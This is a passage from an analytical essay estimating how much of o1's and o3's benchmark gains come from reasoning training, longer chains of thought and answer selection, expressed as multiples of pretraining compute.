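| o1, vote of 64 | 83.3 | 175 | 37 |
| o1, best-rated of 1,000 | 93 | 640 | 92 |

The three o1 rows describe one model with one training run, but the largest multiple is more than seven times the smallest.

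The length of the chain of thought matters even more. OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy against inference compute has no numbers on its horizontal axis, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reads it as showing that accuracy climbs from around 20% to around 80% as compute increases a hundredfold. With R = 10, that raises the multiple from about 3 to about 130. At the bottom of the range, o1 would score below GPT-4.5.

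On these figures, thinking for longer is a much better use of compute than voting. At the chart's rate, 64 times as much thinking would raise the multiple by a factor of about 28, while voting among 64 answers only doubles it. The comparison is rough because o1 was already at its maximum thinking setting when OpenAI added the votes.

*OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024), published a day after o1-preview came out, concluded that when a model can use a variable amount of compute, no single score is objective unless the compute allowed is stated. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines a score as belonging to a model together with a protocol, a set of tasks, the surrounding software and a budget. An estimate of the jump as a multiple of pretraining compute needs to specify the same things.

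Voting over 64 answers helped GPT-4o very little on AIME, although those answers probably used more tokens in total than a single o1 answer. On LiveCodeBench Pro, o3-mini wrote about 16 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-4o. If o1's AIME answers were longer than GPT-4o's by a similar factor, 64 GPT-4o answers would use about as many tokens as four o1 answers. GPT-4o scored 13.4% with 64 votes, while o1 scored 74.4% with one answer. Voting finds the right answer only if it is the most common one. On most AIME problems, GPT-4o's most common answer was wrong, so more samples would not help.

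Taking a majority vote over 64 answers from each model hardly changes o1's lead on AIME. With voting, that lead is worth about 100x in pretraining compute if R = 10. On GPQA, voting raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1% but o1's only from 77.3% to 78.0%, which cut the gap from 27 points to 22. Voting slightly lowered o1's score on the biology questions.

### Training or longer thinking?

OpenAI hasn't published the scores needed to separate the effect of o1's training from that of its inference budget, so the dispute over how much each contributes is about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose extended thinking users can turn off. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, divided the model's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) with extended thinking by its CEG without it, and found that training and thinking contribute roughly equally. Because the two gains multiply, each would be worth about 3.2x if the total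 were 10x.

Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its presumed base. Some of the gain that Ho and Berg credited to training therefore came from longer answers. Extended thinking then multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), used the same data to compare the models at equal token counts. For each test, Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a straight line through them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score falls a little below that line, and the vertical gap is what training adds without extra tokens. Ord attributed the rest of the gain, which comes from writing more tokens, to inference.

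| Test | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share credited to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares conflict with Ho and Berg's less than they seem to, because Ord divided percentage points and Ho and Berg divided compute multiples. Suppose a base model scores 5%, training lifts it to 9% at the same length, and longer thinking takes it to 54%. Training then accounts for 8% of the gain in percentage points but 20% in log-odds, which compute multiples depend on. Relatedly, Ord concedes that a straight line can't be right for the Mock AIME so close to the bottom of the scale, but reports that the training gain stays well below the inference gain with any S-curve.

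The gap at equal tokens also depends on extrapolation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote at least twice as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every setting, so Ord had to extend Claude 3.7 Sonnet's line to the left of all its data points. Because the training gains are only 4 to 9 points, a slight bend in the extended part would change the shares noticeably. All three results also come from one pair of models. Ord points out that if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had other improvements besides reasoning training, the true training gain would be even smaller.

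A more serious objection is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have used the extra tokens. Ord agrees that reasoning training taught the model to use chains up to 30 times as long well, but he still counts the result as inference because someone has to pay for those tokens every time the model runs. This is a sensible way to account for a company's costs, but it is less suitable for deciding what caused the jump.

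Dividing the gain properly between training and extra tokens would require scores for both the base model and the trained model, each with short and long answers. The score for the base model with long answers is missing. If extra tokens would not have helped the base model, training alone adds 6 points on MATH level 5, extra tokens alone add nothing, and the other 28 points require both. Splitting those 28 points equally credits training with 20 of the 34 points, or 59%, instead of Ord's 18%. The same calculation gives 69% on GPQA Diamond and 54% on the Mock AIME.

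### Ordinary models with a larger budget

Several groups have tried to find the missing score by giving ordinary models far more inference compute. Their results depend heavily on whether there is a way to check which of a model's answers is right.

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with o1 in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. They gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct, as though a perfect checker had picked the answer. On easy cases of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of points), GPT-4o's score rose from 42% to 95%, nearly matching o1. On hard cases it barely improved. On the 2025 AIME, its score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

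With five attempts per GPQA question and a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, GPT-4o came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average score. This is weak evidence that sampling can replace reasoning training, because each question has only four options and five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. A perfect checker gives an upper limit on what a model could do, but on a multiple-choice test that limit is nearly uninformative. AIME is harder to guess, though 256 different random answers would still include the right one about a quarter of the time.

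Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the same kind of scoring on open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more likely but adds no new ones.

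They also checked for lucky guesses by reading the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge, at least one correct answer had valid working. So the base model can solve some problems that it nearly always gets wrong, but someone using it on a new problem would have no way to pick the correct answer out of hundreds. Most of these models had reinforcement learning on fairly small sets of problems, so the finding may not extend to o1 or o3.

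Some tasks do come with a checker. On ARC-AGI, a program that reproduces a puzzle's worked examples has a good chance of being right. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and tested them against the examples. ARC Prize reports that GPT-4o scored 43% with this large budget and filter, compared with 5% ordinarily and 18% for o1-preview, the first reasoning model.

Ordinary models do much worse without a checker. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models such as Llama-3.3-70B up to 256 samples per question, along with majority votes, self-ratings and rounds of revision. These models never caught up with the reasoning models on MATH, AIME and GPQA. When the researchers cut a reasoning model's chain of thought short and made it answer at once, its accuracy fell to about the level of the ordinary models. The reasoning models'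 advantage therefore depends on both their training and the tokens they generate, as the objection to Ord's division suggests.

One weakness is that most of their reasoning models were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of distillation can give a model new abilities, so part of the gap may come from R1.

Two other comparisons use equal numbers of tokens, but with models that had already benefited somewhat from reasoning training. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The thinking and non-thinking models scored about the same on MATH-500, but the thinking models led on AIME 2024, and by more on AIME 2025. Harder problems might explain the widening gap, but people found the 2025 exam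 easier than the 2024 one, so Shojaee and colleagues also suspect that the models had seen some of the older problems in training.

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), two distilled reasoning models did better at a given token budget when they skipped the thinking stage and made more attempts. This approach again depends on recognising the right answer among the attempts, but the result suggests that some of what models learn from reasoning training helps even without a long chain of thought.

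### Can better sampling replace the training?

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, challenged the need for further training with a method that uses more inference instead and needs no answer checker. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du raised that probability to a power, which favours answers that are likely as a whole. Their procedure writes part of an answer, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point, and usually keeps the version with the higher probability. With one final answer per problem, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and did better on some tests outside mathematics.

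A year later, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried the method, called power sampling, on harder problems. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, and trained a copy of it with reinforcement learning. Power sampling raised the base model's MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained copy scored 84.4%. On recent AIME exams, power sampling brought no consistent gain over always picking the most likely token. Twice as many answers ended without a result, and more got stuck repeating themselves.

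*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a more accurate version of the sampler, which beats ordinary low-randomness sampling only where the base model already suits the task.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the training has to change only a little of the text. They let the base model write, but whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they inserted the trained model's choice. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way. On 120 AIME problems, the base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained copy 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%, which is 90% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", the trained copy's usual opening, was enough alone to recover 35% of the gain.

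With the borrowed tokens, the base model's answers nearly doubled in length, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the trained copy's 6,500. Apparently the base model could already write most of a long solution but could not steer it. This supports giving training much of the credit, because both models had the same 8,192-token limit and the base model left most of it unused. However, the gain here was only 9 points in a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 65 points for o1.

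These experiments suggest that a model without o1's reasoning training, given o1's inference budget, would recover much of the gain on easy or checkable problems but little of it on AIME. o1's multiple of 85 on AIME therefore depends on the training, even though most of it appears only when the model has enough inference budget to reason at length.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

The o3 preview's results on ARC-AGI are the clearest published example of raising a score by drawing more samples. ARC Prize tested the model at two inference budgets that OpenAI chose, on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen. The figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with prices as updated in December 2025.

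| Samples per puzzle | Score (%) | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7 | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5 | 57 million | $4,560 |

Each sample took about 56,000 tokens at both budgets, so the extra compute went to more samples. The score rose by 12 points with about 170 times as much compute.

The dollar figures are much less stable than the token counts. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle for the larger budget. In *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think*, Gülen (2025) reported in April that ARC Prize had raised its estimate to around $30,000 because it had switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive version of o1. The current figure applies the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens to the same number of tokens.

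o1 scored between 25% and 32% on these puzzles, but Forethought points out that the o1 and o3 tests never used the same inference cost. o3's smaller budget was more than 10 times o1's lowest, and its larger budget more than 1,000 times. The trend lines suggest that o3 was better at equal cost too, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which presumably helped.

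ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version of o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, mostly the easier ones, so ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested earlier, had less inference compute available and had no direct training on the puzzles. Any of these differences could explain the drop from 75.7% to 53%.

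Raising the released model from low to medium effort added 12 points, as many as the preview gained from 170 times the compute. Medium effort cost about twice as much as low effort on the harder second version of the puzzles. If the ratio was similar on the first version, longer thinking again added far more points for its cost than extra samples did.

None of these scores gives a usable multiple of pretraining compute. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 close to 0% and GPT-4o 5%, a trend too flat to extrapolate to 75%. ARC Prize concluded that no amount of extra compute for GPT-4 would have produced o3's results. That may be right for pretraining compute, but Greenblatt's 43% is a reason to doubt it for inference compute, because it slightly exceeds the released o3's score at low effort.

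### Picking the best of many programs

Selection also had a large effect on OpenAI's programming results. OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems to make o1-ioi, its entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that the extra training raised the model's Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807. Throwing out programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement raised it to 2092, and OpenAI's full selection procedure raised it to 2214. Selection therefore accounts for 407 of the 541 points gained, and filtering on the example tests accounts for 285 of those.

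For the olympiad, the full procedure sampled 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The model wrote test inputs, and OpenAI grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. OpenAI then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the test results, and submitted programs from the best ones, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem. This scored 213 points, while 50 random submissions would have averaged 156. Submitting all 10,000 programs scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold, so the model had written enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure didn't pick enough of them.

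o3 depended less on this machinery. It scored 396 at the same olympiad from 1,024 samples per problem, of which OpenAI submitted the 50 with the longest thinking. It had learned to write a slow but reliable program and compare its output with that of the fast one it meant to submit, which does part of the selection inside a single answer.

o3's Codeforces rating of 2724 also came without the hand-built procedure, though it still relied on choosing among more than a thousand samples per problem. GPT-4o would surely have rated higher than 808 with as many samples and a filter for the example tests, so the 1,900-point gap overstates what OpenAI got from training alone.

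### What the longer answers cost

A multiplier compares the compute used in training and leaves out the compute used for each answer. o1 uses more compute per answer than GPT-4o, but so would the larger pretrained model it is compared with. If a developer increases parameters and training text in equal proportion, a run with 85 times the compute produces a model with about nine times the parameters, which needs nine times the compute per token. o1-preview took 14 times as long as GPT-4o on each ARC-AGI puzzle, in line with the 16-fold difference in tokens between o3-mini and GPT-4o. On these rough figures, an o1 answer takes less than twice the compute of one from the hypothetical pretrained model.

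Ord's larger worry is that further progress will keep requiring longer and more expensive answers. Epoch AI agrees that reasoning training helps largely by making outputs longer, but argues that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million by December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

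Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that costs fell by the same 5 to 10 times a year across tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They attribute about 3x of this to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the algorithmic part at 3.2x on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x, so the rate is still very uncertain. Epoch AI says that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to look better on benchmarks than in practice, which would exaggerate the fall in cost.

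If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a 15-fold premium for longer answers would disappear in 14 to 20 months. The o3 preview's larger ARC-AGI budget would take three to four years to fall to $5 per puzzle, about what ARC Prize paid people to solve them. Meanwhile, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes dividing the AI's cost by what a person would charge for the same task, and counting only a rise in that ratio as inference scaling. A model that writes ten times as many tokens to do a job ten times as long is no more expensive relative to a person. The o3 preview cost about 5 times as much as a person with six samples and about 900 times as much with 1,024, so its last 12 points came from inference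 scaling. Redwood Research suspects that most progress during 2025 came instead from models doing larger tasks at the same small fraction of human cost, but it illustrates this with invented numbers and doesn't measure it.

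## How does more reinforcement learning compare with more pretraining?

OpenAI could have used o1's reasoning-training compute to make GPT-4o slightly larger instead. To judge which use was better, we need to know how much compute the reasoning training took and how quickly scores rise with more of it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it used, but its charts give some evidence of how quickly scores rise.

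### What reasoning training cost

In a May 2025 article for Epoch AI, Josh You argues that the tenfold increase in training compute that OpenAI reported from o1 to o3 almost certainly refers to reasoning training alone. The evidence is a graph from the o3 launch video that plots AIME scores against training compute. Its first point is an early version of o1 that scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute.

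That would be very strange if the graph showed total compute. Even if o3's total had been ten times GPT-4o's, a ten-thousandth of it would be 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-3's training compute. A model trained with that little compute would have scored about twice as well on AIME as GPT-4o. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 without most of the pretraining.

For the absolute amount, You looked at other developers' models:

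| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Share of base model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

R1 is the best guide to o1, because its scores are very similar. Nvidia and Microsoft first trained their models on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so those models could manage with less reinforcement learning. But R1's figure is uncertain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a sister model trained without worked solutions, and puts that at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The two models aren't identical, but a fivefold difference from R1's figure shows how rough these estimates are, even for a developer that publishes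 its methods.

If o1's reasoning training took as much compute as You's estimate for R1, it added 1.6% to GPT-4o's estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If o3's took ten times as much, it added 16%. Both percentages are below the 20% that Ho and Berg of Epoch AI consider the likely maximum. On these figures, the tenfold increase in reasoning compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute by 14%.

The true figures could be higher. You thinks o1 is probably a larger model than R1, so each token of training would require more compute. The estimates also leave out the experiments OpenAI needed to find problems and methods that worked, which may have taken far more compute than the final run.

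### Ord's two slopes

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) uses the two charts from the o1 announcement to compare reinforcement learning with inference. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises o1's AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to about 66%.

Ord concludes that the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for inference. The ratio is slightly more than half in percentage points (33 to 60) and almost exactly half in log-odds (1.37 to 2.77). Raising the score from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would therefore take twice as many orders of magnitude of compute, or 10,000 times as much instead of 100. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves the score about as much as using three times as many tokens at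 inference.

The graph from the o3 launch covers a longer range than the o1 chart. Ord reads it as a rise from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute, the last of them from o1 to o3. In log-odds, the slope is similar to the o1 chart's but slightly steeper. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,500 times the compute.

Ord also checked the slope against charts of score versus inference for pairs of models. o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as expected if o3 had ten times the reinforcement learning. GPT-5 likewise matches o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond with about a third of the tokens.

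These comparisons are weaker evidence than the training curves. OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, so Ord can say only that the gap would fit another tenfold increase. In both pairs, the newer model may also have had a better base model, which would account for some of the saving. OpenAI labels the o1 and o3 charts on its release page "Cost vs performance", so a lower price per token could explain part of the gap between those two.

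### From inference to a GPT generation

To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord also needed an exchange rate between pretraining and inference, which he took from two older sources. He interpreted both to mean that 100 times more training is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference. Matching 1,000 times more inference with reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude, six instead of three. On this estimate, a developer would need 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much pretraining, which is one GPT generation.

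Neither source studied reasoning models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Each training run used a single gaming graphics card. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a program plays against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. On the largest board, 9×9, a network trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

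Each tenfold increase in training replaces 15 times the inference, so a hundredfold increase replaces 15 × 15, or 225 times, not 1,000. Jones varied the search only from 1 to 512 positions, so the experiment couldn't have shown a thousandfold exchange.

A more basic mismatch is that AlphaZero has no pretraining. It starts from random play and learns entirely by reinforcement learning. If Jones's result applied directly to o1, ten times more reinforcement learning would be worth 15 times more inference rather than three. In Ord's defence, Jones compared the best networks at each level of compute, which got larger as compute increased. That resembles a series of GPT models more than further training of one fixed network. Still, it is weak support for a conversion rate between pretraining and chains of thought.

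The other source is *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), in which Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed several techniques for making that trade. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results, giving the largest trade possible with each technique in orders of magnitude. The last column of the table extends each technique's exchange rate to a hundredfold increase in training compute.

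| Technique | Training (orders of magnitude) | Inference (orders of magnitude) | Inference worth 100 times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 15 times |
| Tree search, as in AlphaZero | 1.6 | 1.6 | 100 times |
| Pruning (removing parts of a trained network) | about 1 | about 1 | 100 times |
| Many samples, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 790 times |
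| Many samples, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 10,000 times |
| Chain of thought | none given | none given | unknown |

Ord's rate of 1,000 is a reasonable middle value for drawing many samples. But Villalobos and Atkinson give no rate for chain of thought, the technique o1 and o3 rely on. Ord interpreted the same two sources more loosely in an earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where he took ten times more inference to be equivalent to between half and one order of magnitude more pretraining. At that rate, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining takes between 100 and 10,000 times more inference. Doubling the orders of magnitude again gives between 10,000 and 100 million times more reinforcement learning per GPT generation.

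A newer estimate comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It compares models by the number of tokens they need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP need 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ need 1.6 million. MIRI calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or just under 1.2 orders. That is practically the same as Jones's rate for Hex. If a tenfold increase in training compute is equivalent to using 14 times more tokens, matching a GPT generation would take about 40,000 times more reinforcement learning.

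### A check on AIME alone

OpenAI's own AIME scores allow a more direct estimate that doesn't depend on board games. On the line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, used earlier to calculate o1's multiples, a hundredfold increase in pretraining adds 3.46 in log-odds if GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4o's compute. On the o1 chart, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 0.69. Matching the pretraining gain therefore takes

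3.46 / 0.69 ≈ 5.05 tenfold increases, or about 110,000 times the compute.

If GPT-4.5 had only five times GPT-4o's compute, the estimate is 17 million. At the midpoint ratio of seven, it is 950,000, very close to Ord's million. The match is partly luck, given how widely the estimates range, but it suggests that Ord's figure is a fair central estimate for AIME. His figure could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

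The AIME result may not hold for other tests. AIME's checkable answers suit reinforcement learning unusually well, and OpenAI hasn't published comparable training curves for science or practical programming. The o1 training chart also doesn't show how long the answers were at each stage. Models often write more as reinforcement learning proceeds, so part of the gain on the chart may come from extra inference.

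### What the rates imply for o1 and o3

Ord's rates can also be used in reverse, to convert o1's and o3's gains into pretraining. If 100 times more pretraining is worth 1,000 times more inference or 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning, then

pretraining multiple = (inference multiple)^(2/3) = (reinforcement learning multiple)^(1/3)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought are up to 30 times as long as its predecessor's. By this formula, a 30-fold increase would be equivalent to 9.7 times the pretraining, close to Epoch AI's figure of 9x for o1 on GPQA Diamond.

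The agreement may well be a coincidence. The 30 comes from Claude and the 9x from OpenAI's models. o3-mini wrote only about 16 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on programming problems, which would give 6x. Ord's looser range for the exchange rate gives anything from 5x to 30x. The formula also gives the same multiple for every test, but o1's multiple was several times as large on AIME as on GPQA. It also leaves out any improvement from the training when outputs are the same length.

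For the step from o1 to o3, the formula gives 10^(1/3), or about 2.2x, if both models use the same number of tokens. Based on the line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, o3's multiple is 2 to 3 times o1's on GPQA and 4 to 6 times o1's on AIME. Those ratios also include the effects of any extra thinking by o3 and any improvement in its base model, so reinforcement learning plausibly contributed about 2x.

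The jump from o1 to o3 was equivalent to doubling pretraining, which is less than the first jump, but it took little extra compute. If total training compute rose by 14%, using the extra compute for pretraining instead would have increased pretraining only 1.14-fold. The gain from o1 was even larger relative to the compute added, since reasoning training that added perhaps 1.6% produced a model equivalent to one with about nine times the pretraining.

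Much of that first gain seems to have come very early. At the first o1 point on the launch graph, the model had received a thousandth of the final o1's reinforcement learning and already scored about 26%. GPT-4o scored 9% to 13% on AIME 2024, though Ord notes that the launch graph uses another version of the exam. Epoch AI says o1's training included fine-tuning on written-out reasoning as well as reinforcement learning, which may explain the high starting point. Ord's slope measures what further reinforcement learning adds from that point on, so it can't be extended backwards to explain the whole jump from GPT-4o.

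Scaling up reinforcement learning becomes a less efficient use of compute as it takes up more of the total. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the model was trained with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord points out that another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from there would multiply total training compute by 5.5. It would still improve the model only as much as multiplying pretraining compute by about 2.2, so a developer would gain more by spending the extra compute on a larger pretraining run.

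Grok 4 was trained in a data centre with 200,000 chips, so the millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of that size. Ord therefore thinks progress from this source would stop taking relatively little compute after one or two tenfold increases beyond GPT-5.

### How fixed is the slope?

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that for problems a model can already solve with more thinking, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. But it doubts that two charts can support the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, each line has only a few points, and outsiders don't know the details that might affect the slope.

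Ord has partly answered the objection about the axes. Epoch AI was replying to his original post, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), in which he inferred the hundredfold range from the spacing of the axis marks. The November version adds a copy of the o1 charts, also from OpenAI, with relative compute marked on the axes, and this confirms that the range is about a hundredfold. The small number of points is still a problem, although the o3 launch graph extends the range.

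Epoch AI's more important argument is that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. Its example comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning scales. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They fitted the results with an S-curve:

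gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. Epoch AI reads their results as showing that ScaleRL has more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1.

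If the slope doubled, ten times more reinforcement learning would be worth ten times more inference, and a GPT generation would take 1,000 times more reinforcement learning instead of the 1,000,000 times in Ord's estimate. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient for o1 and o3 while it was such a small part of total compute, and that methods and training problems have probably improved a lot since. It concedes that the ScaleRL experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3, so they show only that the slope can change this much.

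Khatri and colleagues' results also give a reason for pessimism that Epoch AI doesn't discuss. Their curves level off, at a pass rate of 61% for ScaleRL. A model near its ceiling gains almost nothing from another tenfold increase in compute, whereas a straight line on a logarithmic axis would mean the same gain from each one. With a fixed model and fixed problems, even a millionfold increase might not produce a GPT generation's worth of improvement.

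However, using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and using a larger base model also raised it. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. Khatri and colleagues could still predict the later part of a stable run from the earlier part. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely matched its results up to 100,000.

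That extrapolation was only twofold, whereas Ord's estimate covers six orders of magnitude. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both S-curves and straight lines to runs with two other model families. How well the curves predicted later scores depended on the mix of training problems and on the subject tested.

### Varying both kinds of training

OpenAI's charts vary the amount of reinforcement learning but keep the pretrained model the same. A proper comparison would vary both, which is too expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied both using small models that play chess. Chess suited the experiment because there are plenty of recorded games and a program can check every move.

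The researchers trained chess networks in the same stages as reasoning models. First, they pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games. They then fine-tuned the networks on examples that listed several possible continuations before choosing one, a chess version of a chain of thought. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a network only if it found every move of the solution. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using networks of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

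Shen and colleagues summarised the results in one equation:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

C is the compute for reinforcement learning, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and the slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. The first term is the score a network reaches with C_ref, which depends on how well it learned to predict moves in pretraining. The correlation between the rankings was 0.93 to 0.99, depending on C_ref.

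The slope rises with pretraining. For a network of a given size, ten times more pretraining data adds between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain from every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. If language models behave similarly, the amount of pretraining that matches a given increase in reinforcement learning depends on how much pretraining the model has already had. Ord's slope would then apply to o1's base model and be too low for a better one.

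Shen and colleagues also used the equation to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter network to 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. With very little compute, more pretraining was better, because reinforcement learning did little to improve a weakly pretrained network.

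Ord's rates imply a similar division. Epoch AI derives a rule for splitting compute between two uses when orders of magnitude of one can be traded for orders of magnitude of the other at a fixed rate. It applies the rule to training and inference, but the mathematics is the same for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If two orders of magnitude of pretraining (one GPT generation) are worth six of reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning is 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. The share changes little with the rate. It is 33% if a GPT generation takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning and 20% if it takes 100 million times more.

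By this standard, OpenAI used too little reinforcement learning for o1, at perhaps 2% of total training compute, and came closer to the right share with o3, at about 14%. That would explain why the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved performance so much for the compute it used. It also suggests that developers should eventually increase both kinds of training together, as Shen and colleagues recommend for larger budgets.

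In the chess experiments, the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on the number of attempts allowed per puzzle. With one attempt, it helped networks of every size. When Shen and colleagues allowed 16 attempts and counted a puzzle as solved if any succeeded, it hardly improved the larger networks, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the network to correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

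When Shen and colleagues left a single run out of the fit, the equation predicted it well, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. The error rose to nearly 5 points when they left out every run of the largest network and predicted those from the smaller ones, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the results to models hundreds of times larger.

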